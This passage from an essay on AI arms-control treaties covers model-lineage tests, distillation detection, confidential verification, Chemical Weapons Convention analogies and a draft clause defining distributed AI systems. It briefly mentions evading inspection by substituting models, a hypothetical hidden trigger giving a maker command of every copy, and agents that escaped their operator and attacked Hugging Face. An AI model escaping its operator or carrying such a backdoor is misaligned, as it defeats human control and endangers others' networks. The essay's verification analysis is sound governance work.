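The exact p-values hold only when the models have the same architecture, and the test can miss a link if someone has altered a model to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues built a second version for cases where a model's owner is uncooperative. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it found every related pair they tried, including cases where they had retrained a whole layer from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had reused from a larger Llama model in a smaller one.

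Other weight comparisons give similar results. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), descendants of small GPT-2 models had average lineage scores of 0.999 out of 1 after compression, 0.98 after fine-tuning and 0.94 after pruning, which removes some of the weights. Each average covers three to nine models.

Merged models need a different calculation. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so an inspector can solve for the proportion that came from each parent. If a certain weight is 0.50 in one parent, 0.30 in the other and 0.42 in the merged model, then the first parent contributed 60%, because 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42. The same proportion should fit hundreds of thousands of weights, since a single weight proves nothing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovered the published proportions of one merged model to within 0.011 this way. It sampled 100 to 300 megabytes from each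 model, while a full model of that size is about 15 gigabytes.

A treaty that compares each model with the root of its family also needs a way to identify the root. Similarity alone isn't enough, because it is the same whether measured from parent to child or from child to parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by adding a third model from the same family. Two children of the same parent have usually changed in unrelated directions, so the angle between them, measured at the parent, is nearly 90 degrees. The angle measured at either child is smaller, because the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction from there. It is 45 degrees if both children changed by the same amount. The method therefore picks the model with the wider angle as the parent. It chose correctly in 95.3% of decisions, on 176 models from 16 families. The researchers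 checked its choices against developers' own descriptions, some of which may be wrong.

### Testing a model by asking it questions

Inspectors will often be able to send a model questions but not see its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes the basic method for this case. Inspectors give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random sentence openings and count how often both continue with the same word. They then repeat the comparison, replacing the possible parent with control models known to be unrelated. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they report a link.

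On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the reported links were real, and 80–90% of the real links were detected. Using more questions uncovered more real links but also more false ones, because models with similar training data began to look related. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls on the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

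Later researchers got very different results from the same method. When Li and colleagues ran it on their own models, it found 146 of 160 real links and reported one false link among 2,400 unrelated pairs. In a harder trial in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), it found only 19.4% of real links when allowed to wrongly link 1% of unrelated pairs. Many of the suspect models in that trial were chat models, which receive questions in a different format from the base models they came from. An error rate measured on one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on another.

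Zhang and colleagues' test, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in an unusual way. Unrelated models often agree on right answers but rarely share 40 unusual mistakes. In one example, a chat version of a Qwen model repeated 39 of its source model's 40 wrong answers, while a separately trained model from the same developer repeated ten, about as many as random guessing among four options would give. Across 56 models and 770 pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of real links at the same 1% false positive rate. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions.

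They also included distilled models, but only existing models that someone had trained further on a stronger model's answers. The test linked each one to the model it started from. This shows that distillation doesn't erase a student's original lineage, but not that the test can identify the teacher.

Query tests can also give exact p-values if the original developer cooperates. Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and developers normally shuffle the examples at random. So if a suspect model retains examples better the later they came in another company's training run, chance is a very unlikely explanation. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models, some merged, and got p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six. The developer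 has to reveal the order of its training data, but the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, may be enough.

### Finding a model's teacher

A student model trained from its own random initialisation counts as independent of its teacher under Zhu and colleagues' definition, and comparing the two models' weights will not reveal the connection. Tests for distillation rely on behaviour instead and are less developed.

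In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a student model's likely teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Several possible teachers answer the same questions, and the researchers measure the probability that the student and its earlier version each assign to every answer. The likely teacher is the one whose answers increased most in probability from the earlier version to the student. With four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had trained for the test. Without the earlier version, the same measure never correctly identified two of the three teachers they had used. Each student in the trial had only one teacher, but commercial developers may use several.

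In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) trained 50 student models on a teacher model's reasoning and 50 on ordinary answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They identified every distilled suspect with no false alarms, but their main trial covered only one teacher and one kind of student. They also assumed that the teacher's owner knew which questions the suspect's owner had sent to the teacher.

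A developer can also mark its model in advance by giving it a slight preference for certain words, which student models then pick up. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) detected this mark in about 80% of texts from students of a marked teacher, compared with 1.3–1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked one. Marking helps a company protect its own model, but a treaty could rely on it only if every developer marked its models.

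### A hundred false links

If a test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs and inspectors run 10,000 such pairs, they should expect about 100 false links. An ordinary inspection could reach that size, because 142 models form 10,011 pairs. If another 50 pairs really are related and the test finds 87.8% of them, the inspectors would have about 144 links on their list. Only 44 of those would be real, so any single accusation would probably be wrong.

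The damage would be worse if the treaty counted all models connected by a chain of links as one family. If 100 false links fell at random among 142 unrelated models, they would join roughly half of the models into a single false family.

Running a second test on the 100 suspicious pairs would leave only one false link if the two tests erred independently. Two query tests might not err independently, since similar training data can cause false links in both. A weight comparison is a better second test because it errs for different reasons.

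Small trials cannot establish very low error rates either. As a rule of thumb, a method that makes no errors in *n* trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false links in 107 comparisons, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, or 280 false links in 10,000 pairs. Li and colleagues found one error in 2,400, for which the corresponding limit is about 0.2%, or 20 false links in 10,000 pairs.

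Tests with exact p-values don't have this problem, because their false-positive rate follows from how training works. If a treaty required a p-value below one in a million, the chance of any false link among 10,000 unrelated pairs would be about 1%. The Llama comparisons easily met that standard. Chen and Du's method could not meet it in practice, because its lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of untaught comparison models. With 50 such models, the lowest p-value is about 2%, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999 models.

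A treaty should therefore require different evidence for different steps. A positive query test would be enough for inspectors to demand training records or a weight comparison, but not to declare a violation. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma should not be the sole basis for enforcement. A finding of descent would need an exact p-value below a limit fixed in advance, and the owner should have a chance to respond with its training records. Evidence of distillation is currently too weak to support a finding on its own, but it could justify testing the student model's abilities.

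The parties would also have to agree beforehand on who does the testing. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the figure for days before someone compared it with the scores for unrelated pairs of models, which were usually between 0.3 and 0.7. No neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. Two rival governments could surely end up in the same position.

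### Testing without handing over the weights

The most reliable tests need the weights of both models, which are among a leading developer's most valuable secrets. Exact copies are easier to detect. Each owner can run its weights file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if a single weight changes. Matching codes show that two files are identical without revealing anything else. This works today, but it cannot detect a descendant that has been even lightly fine-tuned.

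For other descendants, the two sides need a computer that can read both sets of weights and report only the result. New START's inspectors could similarly count warheads without learning their design. One proposal uses the sealed processing that some AI chips already offer, which is supposed to hide data even from the computer's owner. NVIDIA's H100 has this feature, but as of Ansari's April 2026 survey, it did not yet work across several chips. Similar technology on ordinary processors has had repeated security flaws. A lineage test might still be one of the first practical uses of sealed processing, because Zhu and colleagues' basic comparison goes through the models layer by layer and so shouldn't need a large cluster.

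The jointly trusted computing centre in the Oxford report would not depend on one manufacturer's chips. Both governments would inspect its hardware and agree on its software. Each could then deliver its encrypted weights, and the centre would run the agreed test and release only the p-value. Nobody has built such a centre for AI. Harack and colleagues think it could be part of a working system within a few years, but only if governments invest seriously.

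Even a perfect test in such a centre would cover only the file the owner delivered. An operator could submit a harmless model and run a different one on its 5,000 nodes. Inspectors would have to confirm that the nodes were running the tested weights, which is one reason the Oxford proposal also puts verification hardware in the data centres themselves. Without that hardware, inspectors could send the same questions to the tested model and to randomly chosen nodes and compare the answers. This would probably expose an unrelated model, but it might miss a fine-tuned version of the tested one.

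Open-weight families pose a smaller problem, because the root of the family is public and only the operator's version is secret. Inspectors could take the public weights and the test program to the operator's site, so the secret weights would never leave the building. They would still have to either trust the operator's computer to run the test or bring their own and leave it there afterwards.

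## Writing the clause and trying it on cases

New models and new ways of running agents will appear after drafters finish an AI treaty. The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had the same problem with chemicals. They wrote a very broad definition and attached lists, which serve a different purpose from the definition and which members can extend.

### A general rule and a list

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention and publishes its text. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

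The convention permits only peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Types and quantities are easier to check than intentions. A waterworks can justify several tonnes of chlorine by the amount of water it treats, but no laboratory could justify a tonne of sarin as research.

The definition of a chemical weapon also covers its parts "together or separately". As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a toxic chemical and its delivery system each count even when a country stores them apart. Similar wording in an AI treaty would help cover nodes that stay out of contact until the day of an operation.

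The lists, called schedules, set out what states must declare and what inspectors monitor. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine don't have to declare them. The schedules do not determine what is banned. According to the treaty text in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

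The Novichok nerve agents show why the convention needs both parts. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations because listing them could have exposed intelligence sources and shown other countries what to make. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English town of Salisbury. The chemical was not on any schedule, but the attack still violated the convention because of the general purpose criterion. Chemistry World notes that the same was true of chlorine attacks in Syria.

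The OPCW had lacked the right to monitor Novichoks. The members provided it in November 2019 by adding four entries to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors need the schedules to know which laboratories to visit, but without the criterion, a new poison would be legal until diplomats agreed to list it, which in this case took 22 years. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, considers such limitations inherent in lists and recommends that the members reaffirm the criterion.

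Some of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals. Each specifies the core of a molecule and the groups of atoms that chemists might attach to it, and covers every possible combination. One entry covers only a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz want to add the rest of its family, since a country could otherwise make a close relative that is not on the schedule. A list of AI models that named individual weights files would have the same weakness, because even slight fine-tuning produces a new file. The list should name model families, and lineage is better used to define those families than to join nodes into one system.

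An AI treaty could copy the whole arrangement. A general rule would cover any large group of autonomous nodes, whatever models they ran, unless the group had a permitted purpose and its size and its models' abilities fitted that purpose. An annex would list the model families whose users must make declarations. As with the Novichoks, publishing the list would have a drawback, because attackers would learn from it which open-weight models are worth downloading.

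The criterion would be weaker for AI than for chemicals. Engineers know roughly how much chlorine a waterworks needs, but nobody knows how many agents an insurance company needs, so the company could justify almost any number. An agent's purpose can also change with a single instruction. The convention also bans chemical weapons completely, so it doesn't need to say how many a country may have, whereas a treaty that lets armies keep some autonomous drones does.

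### Adding up what one operator controls

The simplest protection against splitting is to add up all the nodes that one person, company or government controls, whether or not the nodes communicate.

Courts and regulators already do something like this with companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give several American examples. Bankruptcy courts can consolidate related companies, labour law can treat several firms as one enterprise, and banking regulators apply tests of common control. They expect such tests to work especially well for leading AI developers, because there are so few of them that an attempt to hide spending in a new subsidiary would be obvious.

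A limit on nodes would cover far more operators, so evasion would be harder to spot. Thousands of businesses may run 100 agents or more, and a front company that rented servers abroad would look like any other customer. The counting rules would also need care. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) allows for one developer that spans several legal entities, and it warns that leaving out discarded or repeated work would let developers hide much of what they do. Operators could hide agents in the same way if a treaty didn't count test or idle ones.

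Adding up nodes by who controls them has the same weaknesses as the test of common command. It misses joint operations by allies and counts unrelated work as one system. A company with 40 departments that each run 30 agents would have a single system of 1,200 nodes, even if no two departments had ever shared a task. The rule can therefore supplement the connection test but can't replace it.

Drafters would also have to define control. If it means the power to direct what a node does, a software maker that can change the instructions of a million agents in an overnight update controls them, while a cloud company that only rents out servers doesn't control its customers' agents. That is probably the right result, since anyone who broke into the software maker would gain the same power. But many companies wouldn't expect the definition to make them operators of a million-node system.

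### Making the operator explain

Inspectors who know how many nodes an operator controls may still not know what the nodes are for, and the operator holds the records that would show it. A presumption puts the burden of proof on the operator. One fact, such as a large number of nodes, is enough for the rule to apply until the operator shows why it should not.

The EU's AI Act contains a presumption of this kind. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The option to rebut makes an ageing threshold less harmful. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that over 200 notable models will exceed even 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Many of their developers could presumably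 show that their models were behind the leading ones, though somebody would have to judge each case.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a harsher rule. It treats any unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits as aimed at superintelligence, with no provision for rebutting that assumption. Inspectors therefore never have to prove what a developer intended. But the draft also allows military action, as a last resort, against activities with that aim, so a mistaken assumption could help to start a war. A state should have the chance to rebut the assumption.

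Some operators could do this fairly easily. Suppose a chatbot company says that its 32,000 sessions serve unrelated customers. If 1,000 of those sessions were secretly working together, inspectors who read the logs of 100 random sessions would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. But the logs contain customers' private conversations, and the company could have edited them beforehand. An army would have a stronger objection, because it could hardly prove what its drones can't do without revealing their software. If it refused, the presumption would let the other parties apply the limits, but they wouldn't learn anything more about the drones.

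### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

Numbers are especially likely to go out of date, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out. A treaty can let a technical body change them, but states then have to accept rules that didn't exist when they signed.

*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a slow procedure for amending the main text and a faster one for technical changes to the annexes. An amendment to the main text fails if any state votes against it. If it passes, every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A technical change binds all the parties if the 41-member Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the change goes to a conference of all the parties. The parties don't have to ratify the change in either case, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in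 Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms.

Even the faster procedure took a long time for the Novichoks. On 14 January 2019 the council recommended adding two families that Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had proposed. Russia, which Britain had accused of the Salisbury attack, objected in April, so all the parties had to decide in November, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. Russia had a rival proposal for five groups of chemicals. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, reports that Russia dropped the fifth group in September, which allowed consensus on both proposals.

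The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 17 months after the council's recommendation. MIRI's draft assumes that the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, it would fall by almost four-fifths over the same period.

The 30-day emergency power in the two superintelligence drafts would work much faster, but the drafts differ on who can keep a change in force. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a council of 15 states decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could bind every country. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes. The US-Chinese council in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has only two members at first, and the draft argues that an agreement is most flexible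 when few parties have to approve changes.

Many governments would resist either arrangement. A country with 800 autonomous drones could join a treaty that sets the threshold at 1,000 and find two years later that six other governments had lowered the threshold to 500. The chemical convention's negotiators guarded against this kind of surprise where they cared most, by excluding from the faster procedure the definitions that relate only to challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another.

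Legislators can be just as cautious about delegating within a single state. According to the California State Assembly, an amendment to SB 53 replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The EU has been more willing to delegate. Maldonado notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself. But EU members had already spent decades giving the Commission such powers, while the parties to an AI treaty would not yet have delegated any.

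A reasonable compromise would let the technical body change a number only within a range fixed in the treaty, such as 500 to 2,000. Every state would then know the strictest possible threshold when it signed. This would not work for long with a limit on computing, because a threefold fall each year would use up a factor of two in under eight months. A count of agents could last longer if the technical body dealt with better models by adding them to the annex.

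### Regulating the operator instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by regulating companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models.

The approach also avoids the need to decide when a modified model is a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new or dangerous abilities in its systems, however it divided them into models. The law could cover risks that no single model contains, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm, and it would also cover teams of agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computing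 to train.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), took the opposing view three weeks earlier. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), it warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players", and suggested that training compute might be the most attractive measure. Spending is a better measure than the number of employees, since even a small team can't easily train a leading model without spending a lot.

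The same criticism is much stronger when a treaty restricts the use of finished models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may spend nothing on research. The If Anyone Builds It draft puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000. If each eight-chip server runs 64 sessions, the chips for 1,000 agents would cost about $4 million, or 0.4% of the spending that triggers the sample law. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for that.

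Legislators can combine model-based and entity-based rules. SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute but reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another entity-based proposal, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

Arms treaties have long set limits on the largest unit, the state. New START capped each country's total, so it didn't need to decide which missiles belonged together. This could work for drones, but a national total for software agents would mostly measure how much a country's businesses use AI. For agents, the operator is more useful as the party that must make declarations and answer questions than as the unit the treaty measures.

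### The clause rewritten

The following version is also an illustration with no official standing:

> (a) An autonomous node is an agent session or a vehicle that can act toward a task without a human deciding each action.
>
> (b) A distributed AI system consists of all autonomous nodes that are under common control, or that exchange or are set up to exchange information in pursuit of a common task, wherever they are and whatever models they run.
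>
> (c) This treaty's limits apply to a system of 1,000 or more nodes, unless its purpose is permitted and its node count and its models' abilities are consistent with that purpose.
>
> (d) An operator shall declare every system in which 100 or more nodes run models from families listed in the annex. If 1,000 or more do, the operator shall show that the exception in (c) applies.
>
> (e) The technical body may change the list, and may change either number to between half and twice its original value. A change lapses after 30 days unless the member states approve it.

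The word "can" in part (a) follows the capability test from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so a node counts even when a human approves everything it does. A system qualifies for the exception in part (c) only if it meets every condition, as with the exemption for cluster munitions.

Lineage now appears only in part (d), where a type rule would list a whole family once inspectors found a dangerous ability in one member. Part (c) still applies to a system that runs unlisted models, but inspectors have to show that the system's purpose is not permitted.

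### Six cases

The verdicts depend on the following assumptions. Ordinary business and research are permitted purposes, while weapons and unauthorised break-ins are not. Every finished model belongs to a listed family. The drones are armed, run copies of one model and spend most of their time in storage. In flight they coordinate by radio, but when the army divides them into twelve groups, each drone communicates only within its own group. The 5,000 firms run ten agents each. The 1,500 cooperating agents, 500 on each of three models, are trying to break into other organisations' networks. The volunteers lend 3,000 home computers to train a model large enough to worry the treaty's members.

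| Case | Should the limits apply? | Sample clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot service with 32,000 sessions | No | No, as wanted: the sessions don't "exchange information in pursuit of a common task" | No, as wanted, once the operator has shown that its "purpose is permitted" |
| 1,200 drones under one command | Yes | Partly: they "exchange information" in flight but not in storage | Yes, as wanted: "under common control" |
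| The same drones in twelve groups of 100 | Yes | No, which is wrong: no connected group has "1,000 or more" | Yes, as wanted: "under common control" |
| 5,000 unrelated firms using one open-weight model | No | No, as wanted: no "common task" | No, as wanted: neither "common control" nor a "common task" |
| 1,500 cooperating agents on three unrelated models | Yes | No, which is wrong: no 1,000 of them "share a lineage" | Yes, as wanted: "whatever models they run" |
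| Volunteer network training one model | Yes | No, which is wrong: the computers are not "autonomous" | No, which is wrong: the computers are not "autonomous" |

The revised clause limits neither the chatbot service nor the 5,000 firms, but it requires more of the service. Because the service could immediately give all its sessions a common task, it has to declare them and explain what they do. The maker of an open-weight model can't normally direct the copies that other people have downloaded. If the 5,000 firms instead rented agents from one provider that could change the agents' instructions, that provider would also have to declare them. A hidden trigger that let the model's maker command every copy would also put the firms' 50,000 agents under common control, but inspectors would know this only if they found the trigger.

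An army could easily avoid the sample clause by keeping the drones in storage or cutting the radio links between groups. Neither would work under the revised clause, and appointing twelve separate commanders wouldn't help either, because the same government controls them all.

### What the revised clause still gets wrong

The volunteer network falls outside the definition because its computers follow a fixed training program and choose no actions of their own. Widening "autonomous" to include them would also cover weather simulations and projects like Folding@home. A separate limit on training would work better. Both superintelligence drafts ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a total the network could in theory reach in about 39 days if each home computer had a tenth of the capacity of an H100.

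Such a limit would be awkward to enforce. If the volunteers lived in 40 countries, each government would have about 75 of the computers on its territory, and a fully decentralised network would have no operator to declare it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it. Each volunteer has much less to lose, although a network that recruits in public is easy to find. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would go further and restrict research into decentralised training and training methods for consumer hardware. Such a restriction would be difficult now that researchers have published working methods.

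The clause also undercounts small groups of very capable agents. An operator that replaced 10,000 weak agents with 175 stronger ones on the same chips would have to declare the new agents but would face no limits. The annex could set lower numbers for the strongest families, much as the chemical convention sets special declaration thresholds for certain Schedule 2 chemicals. But the parties would have to negotiate each lower number, and the technical body would have to keep up with new models.

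An operator could qualify for the exception honestly and later misuse its system. The chatbot service might pass an inspection on Monday and use 5,000 sessions for a cyberattack on Tuesday. The limits would apply as soon as it did so, but inspectors would probably find out only after the attack. The clause also doesn't specify who should declare agents that have escaped their operator, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Part (b) would count them as one system because they worked together, but nobody could explain their purpose.

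The revised clause is 163 words long, seven times the length of the sample clause, and it still does not define "common control" or the permitted purposes. This complexity counts against it, because Lamberth and Scharre found that simple bans hold up better in war.

Armies would cause the most trouble. Because a government controls all its forces, the clause counts all their autonomous drones as one system. Any state with 1,000 of them would be subject to the limits, including one that kept ten at each of 100 bases to watch for intruders and could never launch them together. Drafters could count each base separately, but then an army could keep 999 drones at every base and avoid the limits.
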